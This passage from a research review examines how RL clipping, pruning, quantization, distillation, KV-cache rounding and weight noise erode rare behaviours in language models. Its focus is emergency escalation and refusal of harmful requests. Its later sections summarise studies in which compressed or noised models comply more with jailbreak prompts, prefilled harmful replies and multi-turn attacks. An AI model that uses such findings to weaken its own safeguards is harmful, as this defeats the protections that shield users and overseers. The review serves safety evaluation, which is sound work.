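Nearly all of this reinforcement-learning evidence comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Qi and colleagues came closest to testing safety behaviour when they trained a model on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method reached a higher reward than GRPO, but overall reward doesn't measure whether the model refuses or escalates when it should. However, the clip's arithmetic is the same for any token, so we can still use it to make some predictions about safety behaviour.

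Ratio clipping responds to a low output probability, not to a low training count or trigger rate, so it could slow learning if the model seldom escalates to begin with. Suppose a chatbot escalates in 1% of its responses to a user who reports only jaw pain and nausea, and training samples 16 responses per prompt, as Yu and colleagues did. In 85% of cases, none of the 16 will escalate, and if all 16 then receive the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the prompt, with or without a clip. The clip matters only in the other 15%, where it limits how much the model can learn from the rare success.

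Training has a similar problem when a chatbot already escalates 99% of the time. In 85% of cases all 16 responses succeed, so again there is nothing to learn. DAPO discards such prompts to save effort. This is sensible for mathematics, but it means training seldom reinforces a behaviour the model already performs reliably.

The clip also does little to protect that behaviour from erasure, because it applies only to the tokens in the current batch of responses. If one training prompt in 10,000 describes a heart attack and each batch has 512 prompts, about 95% of batches contain no such prompt. Suppose the developer penalises needless escalation on harmless questions about chest pain, and the model becomes more reluctant to escalate in general. The clip limits the change on the harmless questions, but nothing in the batches without a heart attack prompt measures how the response to a real heart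 attack has changed.

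## What pruning and quantization do to rare classes and rare facts

Developers usually prune or quantize a model after training, so either step can erase behaviours the model has already learned. The risk to a rare behaviour depends partly on the criterion for selecting which weights to change, because most methods score a weight by its effect on ordinary text.

### How each method decides what to change

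Suppose a small part of a network multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the results. The second input is close to zero in ordinary text and reaches 5 only when a user describes a medical emergency. The table shows how the weights change under two kinds of pruning, which each remove two of the four, and under rounding.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.68 | 0.43 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
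| Typical input size in ordinary text | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight size × input size | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| After magnitude pruning | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| After activation-aware pruning | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| After 4-bit rounding | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and needs no data. Here it happens to keep the weight that matters in an emergency.

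Activation-aware pruning also considers how strong each weight's input usually is. Wanda, a popular version, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. It removes the second weight first because that weight's input is usually very small on ordinary text. In an emergency, the weight would have added 0.43 × 5 = 2.15 to the result, but after pruning it adds nothing.

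Rounding does much less harm here. If the sixteen values that 4 bits allow run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the second weight becomes 0.4, and its contribution in an emergency falls only from 2.15 to 2.0. But weights are rounded in groups, often of 128, and the largest weight in each group sets the step size. If another weight in the group were 2.8, the steps would be 0.4 wide and the fourth weight would round to zero.

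Structured pruning removes larger parts of a model, such as whole layers. ShortGPT, for example, runs sample text through the model and removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input. A layer that mattered only in emergencies would look dispensable if the sample text contained none.

### What calibration data leave unprotected

Most of these methods rely on calibration data, a small sample of text that they use to decide which weights matter. The role of this sample is clearest in SparseGPT, a pruning method whose objective Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, give as

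$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \lVert WX - \widetilde{W}X \rVert^2.$$

The method chooses pruned weights W̃ that keep a layer's output as close as possible to that of the original weights W on X, the inputs the layer receives from the calibration text. An input that never appears in X adds nothing to the error, so the method can remove weights that matter only for that input without increasing the error.

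Including emergencies in the calibration text at their natural rate would hardly help. In the example, removing the second weight causes an average squared error of about 0.002 on ordinary text, compared with 0.27 for the third and 0.31 for the fourth. In an emergency the error is 4.6, but if emergencies are 1 in 10,000 inputs, that raises the average by only 0.0005. For Wanda's rule to keep the second weight, emergencies would have to make up about 7% of the calibration text.

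Calibration sets are small in practice. Wu and colleagues used 32 passages of web text for pruning and 128 for quantization. If one passage in 10,000 described an emergency, the 32 pruning passages would have a 0.3% chance of including one.

The danger is greatest for weights that only the rare behaviour uses, such as those that help a chatbot recognise an unusual symptom. Calibrating on ordinary text protects any weights that everyday medical questions also need. These two studies don't show how much this matters in practice, since neither varied the calibration data.

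### Early evidence from photographs

Research on this question began with image classifiers. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* trained 30 classifiers on ImageNet at each level of pruning, to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. It then tested, for each of the 1,000 classes, whether accuracy had changed by more or less than average.

| Constraint | Average accuracy | Classes that shifted significantly |
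|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% pruning | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruning | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruning | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruning | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit rounding | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point rounding | 76.5% | 119 |

The researchers concluded that rounding does less uneven harm than pruning, which is true of the settings they compared. But 90% pruning is a far harsher constraint than 8-bit rounding. At the same average accuracy of 76.5%, rounding shifted 119 classes and pruning shifted 68. The smallest counts are weak evidence of harm, because a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance.

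ImageNet has nearly the same number of photographs in each class, so class frequency can't explain these shifts. Difficulty is a better explanation. The researchers picked out the images whose most common predicted label changed under pruning, and 85 volunteers examined a sample of these alongside other images. About 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The dataset's label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. Even the unpruned classifiers correctly labelled only 40% of the images whose prediction changed at 90% pruning.

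These experiments also don't show erasure in the strict sense. The researchers pruned gradually during training, so the shrinking network may have done worse on a class because it never learned that class well.

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) used data with a real imbalance to train classifiers to judge whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for non-blond women.

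This looks like a clear case of pruning harming a rare group, but non-blond men are not rare in the data. The rare group is blond men, and the rates at which the classifiers missed blond hair give a more mixed picture:

| | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.9% → 73.2% | 37.4% → 32.1% |
| Absolute drop | 7.7 points | 5.3 points |
| Retention | 90% | 86% |
| Growth in errors | 1.40 times | 1.08 times |

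Blond men did worse only in retention. They had less to lose, because the original classifiers already missed most of them.

### Why small groups might lose more

A mathematical account of the problem comes from Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. They derive an upper limit on R(a), the amount by which pruning raises the loss for a group a. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

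$$R(a) \le \lVert g_a \rVert \, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_a \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2,$$

where Δθ is the total change to the weights, g_a is the group's average gradient at the end of training, and λ_a is its curvature, which measures how sharply the group's loss can bend as the weights move. Nothing in the formula is specific to pruning, so it should apply to rounding too.

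The gradient term tends to be larger for small groups. Training settles where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. With 9,900 common examples and 100 rare ones, the two groups' total gradients must be equal in size and opposite in direction, so the rare group's average gradient is 99 times as long as the common group's. The same change to the weights can therefore raise the rare group's loss much more.

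The curvature of the loss depends partly on how sure the model is. For a classifier that answers yes or no, it contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A group whose examples have small margins is therefore more exposed to damage from compression, whether or not it is rare.

Tran and colleagues tested the account on a dataset of face images. Under heavy pruning, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest ethnic group, which made up 42% of the images, but fell sharply for the smallest, which made up 7%. Accuracy for the smallest group was already much lower before pruning, so the drop could be due to the group's rarity, the difficulty of classifying its images, or both.

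The gradient term can also be close to zero, because a network that fits every training example almost perfectly has near-zero gradients for every group. Rarity would then matter mainly if it left the model with smaller margins.

### Rare diseases

The strongest evidence that pruning harms rare classes more comes from medical images. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 classifiers on each of two large sets of chest X-rays, then pruned the smallest weights without retraining. Average performance held steady until they had removed at least 60% of the weights, but performance on rare diseases fell earlier and further. They also measured how much they could prune before the score for each disease fell by a fifth. This amount was larger for more common diseases, with a rank correlation of 0.61 on one dataset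 and 0.93 on the other.

They also found that diseases which often occur in the same patients declined in similar ways. Emphysema is far more common than pneumomediastinum, a leak of air into the centre of the chest. Based on frequency alone, their curves should have differed by about 0.58 on a scale where 0 means identical, but they differed by 0.18. This fits the idea that what a model learns from common cases can help it with rare ones, although the similarity could also arise because the two diseases appear in many of the same test images.

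*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four pruning methods, two kinds of network and a second dataset, of skin lesions. It covered 20 levels of pruning, from none to 95%, with three random seeds each, for a total of 960 configurations. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease and 88 with pneumomediastinum, a ratio of 507 to 1. The ratio between the most and least common skin lesion classes was 54 to 1.

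The four methods differed in when they removed weights:

| Method | Weights it removes | Training after pruning? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The smallest | No |
| Random | Any | No |
| SNIP | Those with the smallest product of weight and gradient | Yes |
| GraSP | Those that matter least for keeping later gradients strong | Yes |

Khalid and colleagues applied magnitude and random pruning to classifiers that had already learned the diseases, so any drop in performance meant that pruning had erased some of what they had learned. With SNIP and GraSP, they pruned a network trained only on everyday photographs and then taught it the diseases, so a drop meant that the smaller network had failed to learn them. Performance on rarer classes generally declined earlier and further under all four methods. SNIP preserved performance best overall, perhaps partly because its networks trained after pruning.

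The researchers suggest that training includes so many examples of common diseases that a network develops several overlapping ways to recognise them, and can lose some without much harm. It may have only one way to recognise a rare disease. They didn't test this hypothesis.

Both medical studies report the relative fall in average precision, which probably exaggerates the gap between rare and common classes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images with a disease above images without it. Random ranking scores roughly the share of test images in the class, which is 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for a calcified aorta, the rarest class in the test set. Suppose these two classes start at 0.70 and 0.20, and pruning halves each one's advantage over random ranking. The common class falls to 0.54, a loss of 23%, and the rare class falls to 0.10, a loss of 49%.

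Part of the contrast between the very common classes and the very rare ones comes from the score itself. This can't explain the whole pattern, because most of the diseases are uncommon enough that random ranking would score close to zero, and the correlation with frequency holds across all the classes.

### Well-known and obscure facts

Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in language models. They compressed three openly released chat models (Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with 8 or 9 billion weights) using 11 methods at various strengths. Their main test was PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions on subjects such as films and people. They divided the questions into three equal groups by views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on the most-viewed group than on the other two.

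The table compares each group's retention with retention across all the questions, in percentage points.

| Constraint | Well-known facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant) | Within 5.3 | Within 5.3 |
| Removing 50% of individual weights | 1.3 to 13.8 lower | 16.5 to 28.4 higher |
| Keeping two of every four weights, or four of every eight | 3.6 to 14.4 lower | 22.7 to 39.5 higher |

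Removing whole layers with ShortGPT also produced wide gaps, with retention up to 42 points higher for obscure facts than for well-known ones in Llama, 45 in Qwen and 53 in Gemma. The gaps were widest with 10% to 15% of the layers removed. They narrowed at 25%, where the models had lost most of both kinds of fact. A second method of choosing which layers to remove caused little change in the balance between obscure and well-known facts in Qwen and Gemma when it removed up to 15% of the layers.

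Obscure facts had the higher retention in 104 of 105 combinations of model and setting. The exception was Qwen with one kind of 4-bit rounding. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, they did so in 82 of 105 combinations, and the gaps were smaller.

Rounding to 4 bits still changed many individual answers. Llama, rounded with GPTQ, gave wrong answers to 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Its median confidence in these new errors was 0.50 for obscure facts and 0.60 for well-known ones, on a scale calibrated to the model's accuracy. A chatbot that should defer when unsure may therefore fail to do so after compression, because it is still confident about facts it has lost.

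### Do guesses inflate retention?

A model can answer some questions about obscure subjects without knowing the fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, notes that a person's name often reveals their country, and that a model can guess the most common answer when few answers are possible, such as red for a colour. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The small improvement with size suggests that most of the correct answers did not come from memory. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) uses low Wikipedia traffic as a criterion for collecting examples of guesswork.

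Correct guesses that survive compression would raise measured retention most for obscure facts, where they make up a larger share of the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 45% of well-known questions and 15% of obscure ones correctly, with guesses accounting for 12 percentage points in each group. If compression destroys 70% of what the model remembers but does not affect the guesses, accuracy falls to 21.9% on well-known questions and 12.9% on obscure ones. The model therefore retains 49% of its original accuracy on well-known questions and 86% on obscure ones. This 37-point gap is as large as many that Wu and colleagues measured, although the model lost the same share of what it remembered in both groups.

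Low starting accuracy also inflates retention because compression corrects some wrong answers, and a group that starts with more wrong answers has more that can be corrected. If a model loses 30% of its right answers and corrects 2% of its wrong ones in each group, retention is 72% for a group that starts at 45% accuracy and 81% for one that starts at 15%.

Wu and colleagues partly dealt with this second problem by counting only the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The models still lost a larger share of well-known facts in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. This count excludes lucky guesses that became correct only after compression, but still includes those that stayed the same. A better test would use only facts that are hard to guess, such as who directed a film.

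The study is therefore good evidence that compression does not generally erase obscure facts first, but much weaker evidence that well-known facts are more fragile.

### Reconciling the diseases and the facts

The two 2026 findings conflict less than they seem to, because their measures are biased in opposite directions. One makes common diseases look more robust because even a random ranking scores higher on them, while the other makes obscure facts look more robust because guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers. Correcting both biases would bring the results closer together, though nobody has calculated by how much.

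The models had also learned different things. An X-ray classifier has to learn a category from as few as 88 images and distinguish it from others with thousands. The language model had already failed on most of the obscure questions before compression. When it did answer one correctly, it had either used a clue in the wording or stored the fact unusually well, so the facts it could still lose may have been harder to erase.

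The damage also depends on how much of the model is pruned. The X-ray classifiers in the 2023 study had so much spare capacity that removing half their weights did not significantly change their average score, and their losses were greatest at up to 95% pruning. The language models had lost a great deal by 50% pruning and had mostly collapsed by 70%.

Results also differ among language models. Ning and colleagues compressed six models with 7 to 70 billion weights and tested them on school and professional subjects, using a Chinese test, and on particular people and characters, which the researchers treat as long-tail knowledge. The models usually retained more of their performance on the broad subjects. The gap was modest after 4-bit rounding and wider after pruning half the weights. But the two tests differ in topic and difficulty as well as rarity, and the researchers didn't sort the questions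 by frequency. Wu and colleagues' comparison is better in that respect, despite the guessing.

Whether an ability survives compression may depend more on the kind of ability than on how often training covered it. *UniComp* (2026) reports that pruned models kept most of their scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests but got much worse at reasoning, following instructions and working in several languages. Ning and colleagues found that compressed models were usually better at following individual instructions than at following every instruction in a prompt at once. Escalation often requires doing two things together, because the chatbot has to recognise the danger and follow a policy that overrides its usual way of answering.

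Ordinary 4-bit rounding probably won't damage behaviours specifically because they are rare, although it may still damage some of them. Pruning half the weights or removing layers is much riskier for both rare and common behaviours. None of these studies measured escalation, and evidence on refusals after compression has to come from separate experiments. Until a developer has tested the behaviour itself, the original model's success rate and margin are probably better predictors of damage than the number of times the behaviour appeared in training.

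### Distillation

Distillation makes a smaller model by training a "student" to match the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2022) notes that distillation often raises average accuracy while lowering accuracy on rare classes and subgroups. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) adds that a student can inherit the teacher's weakness on them. Both papers improved results for the group with the worst results by changing what the training rewards, for example by giving some groups more weight. *Teacher's pet* (2021) found that a modified form of distillation raised both average accuracy and accuracy on the worst class. All three papers concern classifiers. A chatbot student faces a further problem because it learns only from the prompts that the developer gives the teacher. If the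 developer uses a million ordinary conversations and heart attacks come up in 1 of every 10,000, the student gets about 100 examples of how to respond to a heart attack, however many the teacher had.

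## What compression and weight noise do to refusals

A compressed model can refuse far fewer harmful requests than its original while the rest of its output looks as good as before. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six language models with 1 to 7 billion weights, each in up to eight compressed formats, for a total of 45 compressed versions. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, while the text quality score (how closely the output matches reference answers) never fell by more than about 2 points.

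Six of the formats belong to GGUF, a family common on home computers. The number after the Q in their names is roughly the number of bits per weight. AWQ and GPTQ are 4-bit methods that use calibration data.

| Format | Builds tested | Builds where quality held but refusals fell | Fall in those builds (points) | Largest change in any build, by the AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | – | 2.6 |
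| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | – | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | – | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | – | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 11.4, 12.3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 15.9, 22.7, 61.8 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 12.3, 20.9, 55.5, 68.2 | 51.4 |

The GPTQ build of a Llama model with 1 billion weights had the largest fall, but its quality score rose by 8.5 points. A developer who tested safety only in builds with suspicious quality scores would have approved it. No general rule for predicting safety from quality would have helped, because the direction of the relationship varied between models for all 36 pairs of quality and safety measures that Kadadekar compared.

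The number of bits doesn't explain the pattern either. Q4_K_M uses about as many bits per weight as AWQ and GPTQ, but none of its builds is on the list. However, the GGUF builds ran in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds. If the programs presented the conversation to the model differently, that may have caused some of the fall in refusals, rather than rounding. This is worth checking because a quality score rose by 8 points after compression, which is odd.

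The results also depend on how refusals are scored. The falls in the fourth column use the paper's direct refusal score, while the last column uses labels from a judge model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Q3_K_S build on the list would not have reached the 10-point threshold. A second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers from the safety tests. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them and left all ten builds on the list, but no person checked either set of labels.

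Builds that refused less often tended to open their remaining refusals in more varied ways. A risk score based on four such features of wording flagged all ten builds and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the cut-offs using the same builds, so the score may do worse on others.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* is a smaller but better controlled study, in which Ege Kaya of the University of British Columbia tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. To measure how easily someone can bypass a refusal, one test gave each model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which the model had to continue. In the other test, the models wrote the whole reply to each of 400 prompts from a collection of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round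 a model's safeguards.

| Change after 4-bit rounding (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already started | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

A positive number means more harmful or compliant replies. Only two of the six changes were significant after correction for the number of tests, and they had opposite signs. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%.

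The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had written them, and by these labels the shift was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The AI judge often rated a reply harmless when it had begun to comply but was cut off at the 128-token limit. The 4-bit copy was worse by both methods.

It would be tempting to call the 4-bit Llama safer, but it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. It seems to have become warier of the style. (Kaya hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main tests.)

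Rounding to 8 bits produced no significant shift after correction in any of the three models. It changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of the prompts in the first test, but these changes mostly cancelled out. A tiny change to the weights can alter one early word, which may change the rest of the reply. When Kaya let two of the original models choose words partly at random, two runs of the same model also disagreed, on 15% of prompts for one model and 19% for the other. A single refusal that disappears after compression is therefore very weak evidence of damage.

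### The pattern of the error and its size

Rounding changes every weight a little, so perhaps any change of that size would have shifted refusals in the same way. Kaya tested this by giving the original models false rounding errors. Take a weight of 0.43 that rounding turns into 0.4, an error of −0.03. The false errors were of four kinds:

- Shuffled errors: the weights in a group of 64 exchange their errors, so this weight gets the error of another.
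- Random errors: each weight gets a random number, with the same overall size as the real errors.
- Mirrored errors: every error changes sign, so 0.43 becomes 0.46.
- Scaled errors: every error is halved or doubled, so 0.43 becomes 0.415 or 0.37.

The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, for the two cases with a significant shift.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already started | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
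|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (three copies) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random (three copies) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of the shift depends on which weights the rounding error moves up and which it moves down, not on the size of the error. Shuffled and random copies of the error produced an average shift close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirrored error moved each model the opposite way from real rounding, and increasing the real error moved each model further in the original direction.

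The size of the error still matters because it limits how far refusals can drift. One random copy made Llama-3.2-3B 6.5 points more compliant, and one shuffled copy made it 7.3 points less compliant. Neither mirrored result was significant by itself, though both differed clearly from the result of real rounding. The shuffled copies of Llama-3.2-3B also averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the shift from real rounding. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error, which may explain why part of the effect remained. Six false errors per model are enough to rule out a simple effect of size, but they give only a rough estimate of a typical disturbance's effect.

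Audits could disagree even about the same model because each format rounds the weights differently and so makes its own pattern of errors. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M shifted neither. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 points less often, whereas Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The two studies also used different prompts and software, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kaya also cites a 2025 audit of 66 quantized builds, in which Kharinaev and colleagues found that no method was consistently the safest.

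General measures of damage did not detect some of these shifts. A common check is how well the compressed model predicts ordinary text or the original model's replies. With half the real rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B scored almost the same as the original on this check but was 5.8 points less compliant. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, damaged prediction the most in every model, but it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the first test.

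### Random noise in weights and activations

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared rounding with random noise in a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They measured how often the model complied with a standard set of harmful requests, as scored by a classifier made for that set, the general safety classifier Llama Guard, and a simple check for the usual opening words of a refusal. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

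| Disturbance | Perplexity | Test-set classifier | Llama Guard | Opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weak weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Medium weight noise | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Strong weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
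| Activation noise, 8% | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

(The percentages for activation noise are relative to the usual spread of the activations.)

Medium weight noise harmed general prediction much more than 4-bit rounding did, yet rounding led to more harmful replies by all three methods. This fits Kaya's finding that rounding error can affect refusals in a way that random noise of similar size doesn't. But Liu and colleagues didn't match the noise to the rounding error in size, so their comparison is less direct.

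Liu and colleagues found that noise in the activations also weakened refusals. They cite Shahani and colleagues (2025), who injected such noise and found that it weakened a model's safeguards. At the strongest noise level Liu and colleagues tried, Llama Guard flagged 63% of replies as unsafe, but the test-set classifier counted only 23% as successful attacks. Perplexity had risen to 22 at that level, so many of the replies may have been too garbled to be useful.

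Privacy noise acts during training, when later steps can correct some of the damage, whereas noise in finished weights or activations goes uncorrected. The results in the table therefore show how easily a disturbance can weaken refusals that a model has already learned, but they provide little evidence about whether privacy noise would stop it from learning them.

### Compressing a model's working memory

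Developers can compress a model's working memory, called the key-value (KV) cache, without changing its weights. At every layer, the cache holds two lists of numbers for each token the model has read or written. It grows with the conversation, so developers often round these numbers to save space.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance when the KV cache was quantized. That share often jumped at a particular number of bits, which differed widely between models.

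| Model | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.7% at 3 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits |

Any ordinary test would have exposed the damage to Qwen-2.5-7B, whose perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits. Some of its apparent compliance at 4 bits may have been gibberish. The result for Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%. Llama 3.1, by contrast, became much worse at predicting text at 3 bits but still refused nearly everything it had refused before.

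Larger models didn't always keep their refusals. A Mistral model with 24 billion weights kept them at 4 bits, but a Qwen model with 72 billion weights lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Heavy rounding could also leave a model unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At 2 bits, a Yi model with 9 billion weights complied with 55% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 85%.

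Xu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to rounding many numbers on one shared scale. Four bits allow 15 steps, so if the scale has to cover a range of 15, each step is 1 wide. If the numbers that signal a harmful request only vary between −0.4 and 0.4, they all round to zero and the signal is lost. If those numbers had their own scale, its steps would be about 0.05 wide and the signal would be preserved. Perplexity hardly changes because it depends on all the numbers, and most of them are too large to round to zero.

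In other models, the numbers that carry the refusal signal are among the largest, so a finer scale doesn't help much. In a third group, the signal is spread over many layers, and small losses add up. The researchers located the weak points by rounding the memory of one layer at a time to 3 bits. Rounding one layer removed 69% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, but rounding any one layer of Gemma-2-9B removed at most 5.4%. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute such differences to how developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse, rather than to its architecture.

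Even 8-bit memory didn't always preserve refusals. When Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the model lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit memory format and 7.1% with another. In simulation, it lost only 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit values. The two vLLM formats cover a wider range of numbers, but with less precision. Kaya's reassuring results for 8-bit weights therefore don't extend to 8-bit memory.

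Compressing the cache, which holds the earlier messages, could matter particularly for emergencies that become clear only over a long conversation. The closest evidence is a test in which attackers built up to a harmful request over several turns. With the cache compressed to 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B complied in 75% of the cases it had originally refused, while Mistral-7B complied in none.

### Pruning, distillation and random sampling

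Pruning and distillation have equally uneven effects. *UniComp* scores safety by averaging resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones. The table shows the share of the original model's reasoning and safety scores that remained after compression.

| Constraint | Llama 3.1 8B: reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Qwen 2.5 7B: reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B: safety |
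|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% pruning (Wanda) | 40% | 101% | 79% | 77% |
| 50% pruning (SparseGPT) | 48% | 101% | 76% | 78% |
| 4-bit rounding (AWQ) | 87% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| 4-bit rounding (GPTQ) | 81% | 84% | 99% | 87% |
| 8-bit rounding (SmoothQuant) | 88% | 102% | 97% | 96% |
| Distillation | 47–61% | 84–86% | 57% | 72% |

Pruning removed more than half of Llama's reasoning score but none of its safety score, whereas Qwen lost over a fifth of each. Across 17 combinations of model and method, retained performance and retained safety were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). GPTQ was the weakest of the three rounding methods for safety in both models. AWQ did well in both, though not in Kadadekar's tests.

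A safety score near 100% can hide a loss of refusals. The score averages refusals and over-refusal, so a drop in over-refusal can offset the loss. A badly damaged model may also fail to give harmful advice only because it can no longer give good advice about anything.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. Rounding to 4 bits left the success rate of harmful requests unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clear damage was mainly in SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards and saw the rate rise from 18.5% to 36.0%.

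A higher temperature made vulnerable models much less consistent, even when their average rate of harmful replies barely changed. Combining rounding with a higher temperature mostly did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the same model refused in some runs and complied in others. A developer who finds that a compressed model sometimes complies with harmful prompts should therefore check whether the original does too.

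### Recognising danger and responding to it

A model may fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise the danger, or recognises it and helps anyway. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tried to measure recognition separately. They gave models 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sounded alarming, and checked whether the activations just before each reply favoured words for things like risk or illegality. Their score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more of these words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

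Four of the six models scored about 0.97 or higher before compression. Rounding to 8 bits changed no score by more than 0.011. Rounding to 4 bits also made little difference to most models, but the score of the smallest, which has 1.7 billion weights, fell from about 0.90 to 0.85.

Rounding to 4 bits did not raise the share of harmful replies in any of the six models, and in the smallest the share fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the main danger of rounding is a greater willingness to comply, because words associated with complying became more prominent on harmful requests in several 4-bit models. This internal change may reveal a weakness that harder prompts would expose, but the experiment didn't test that.

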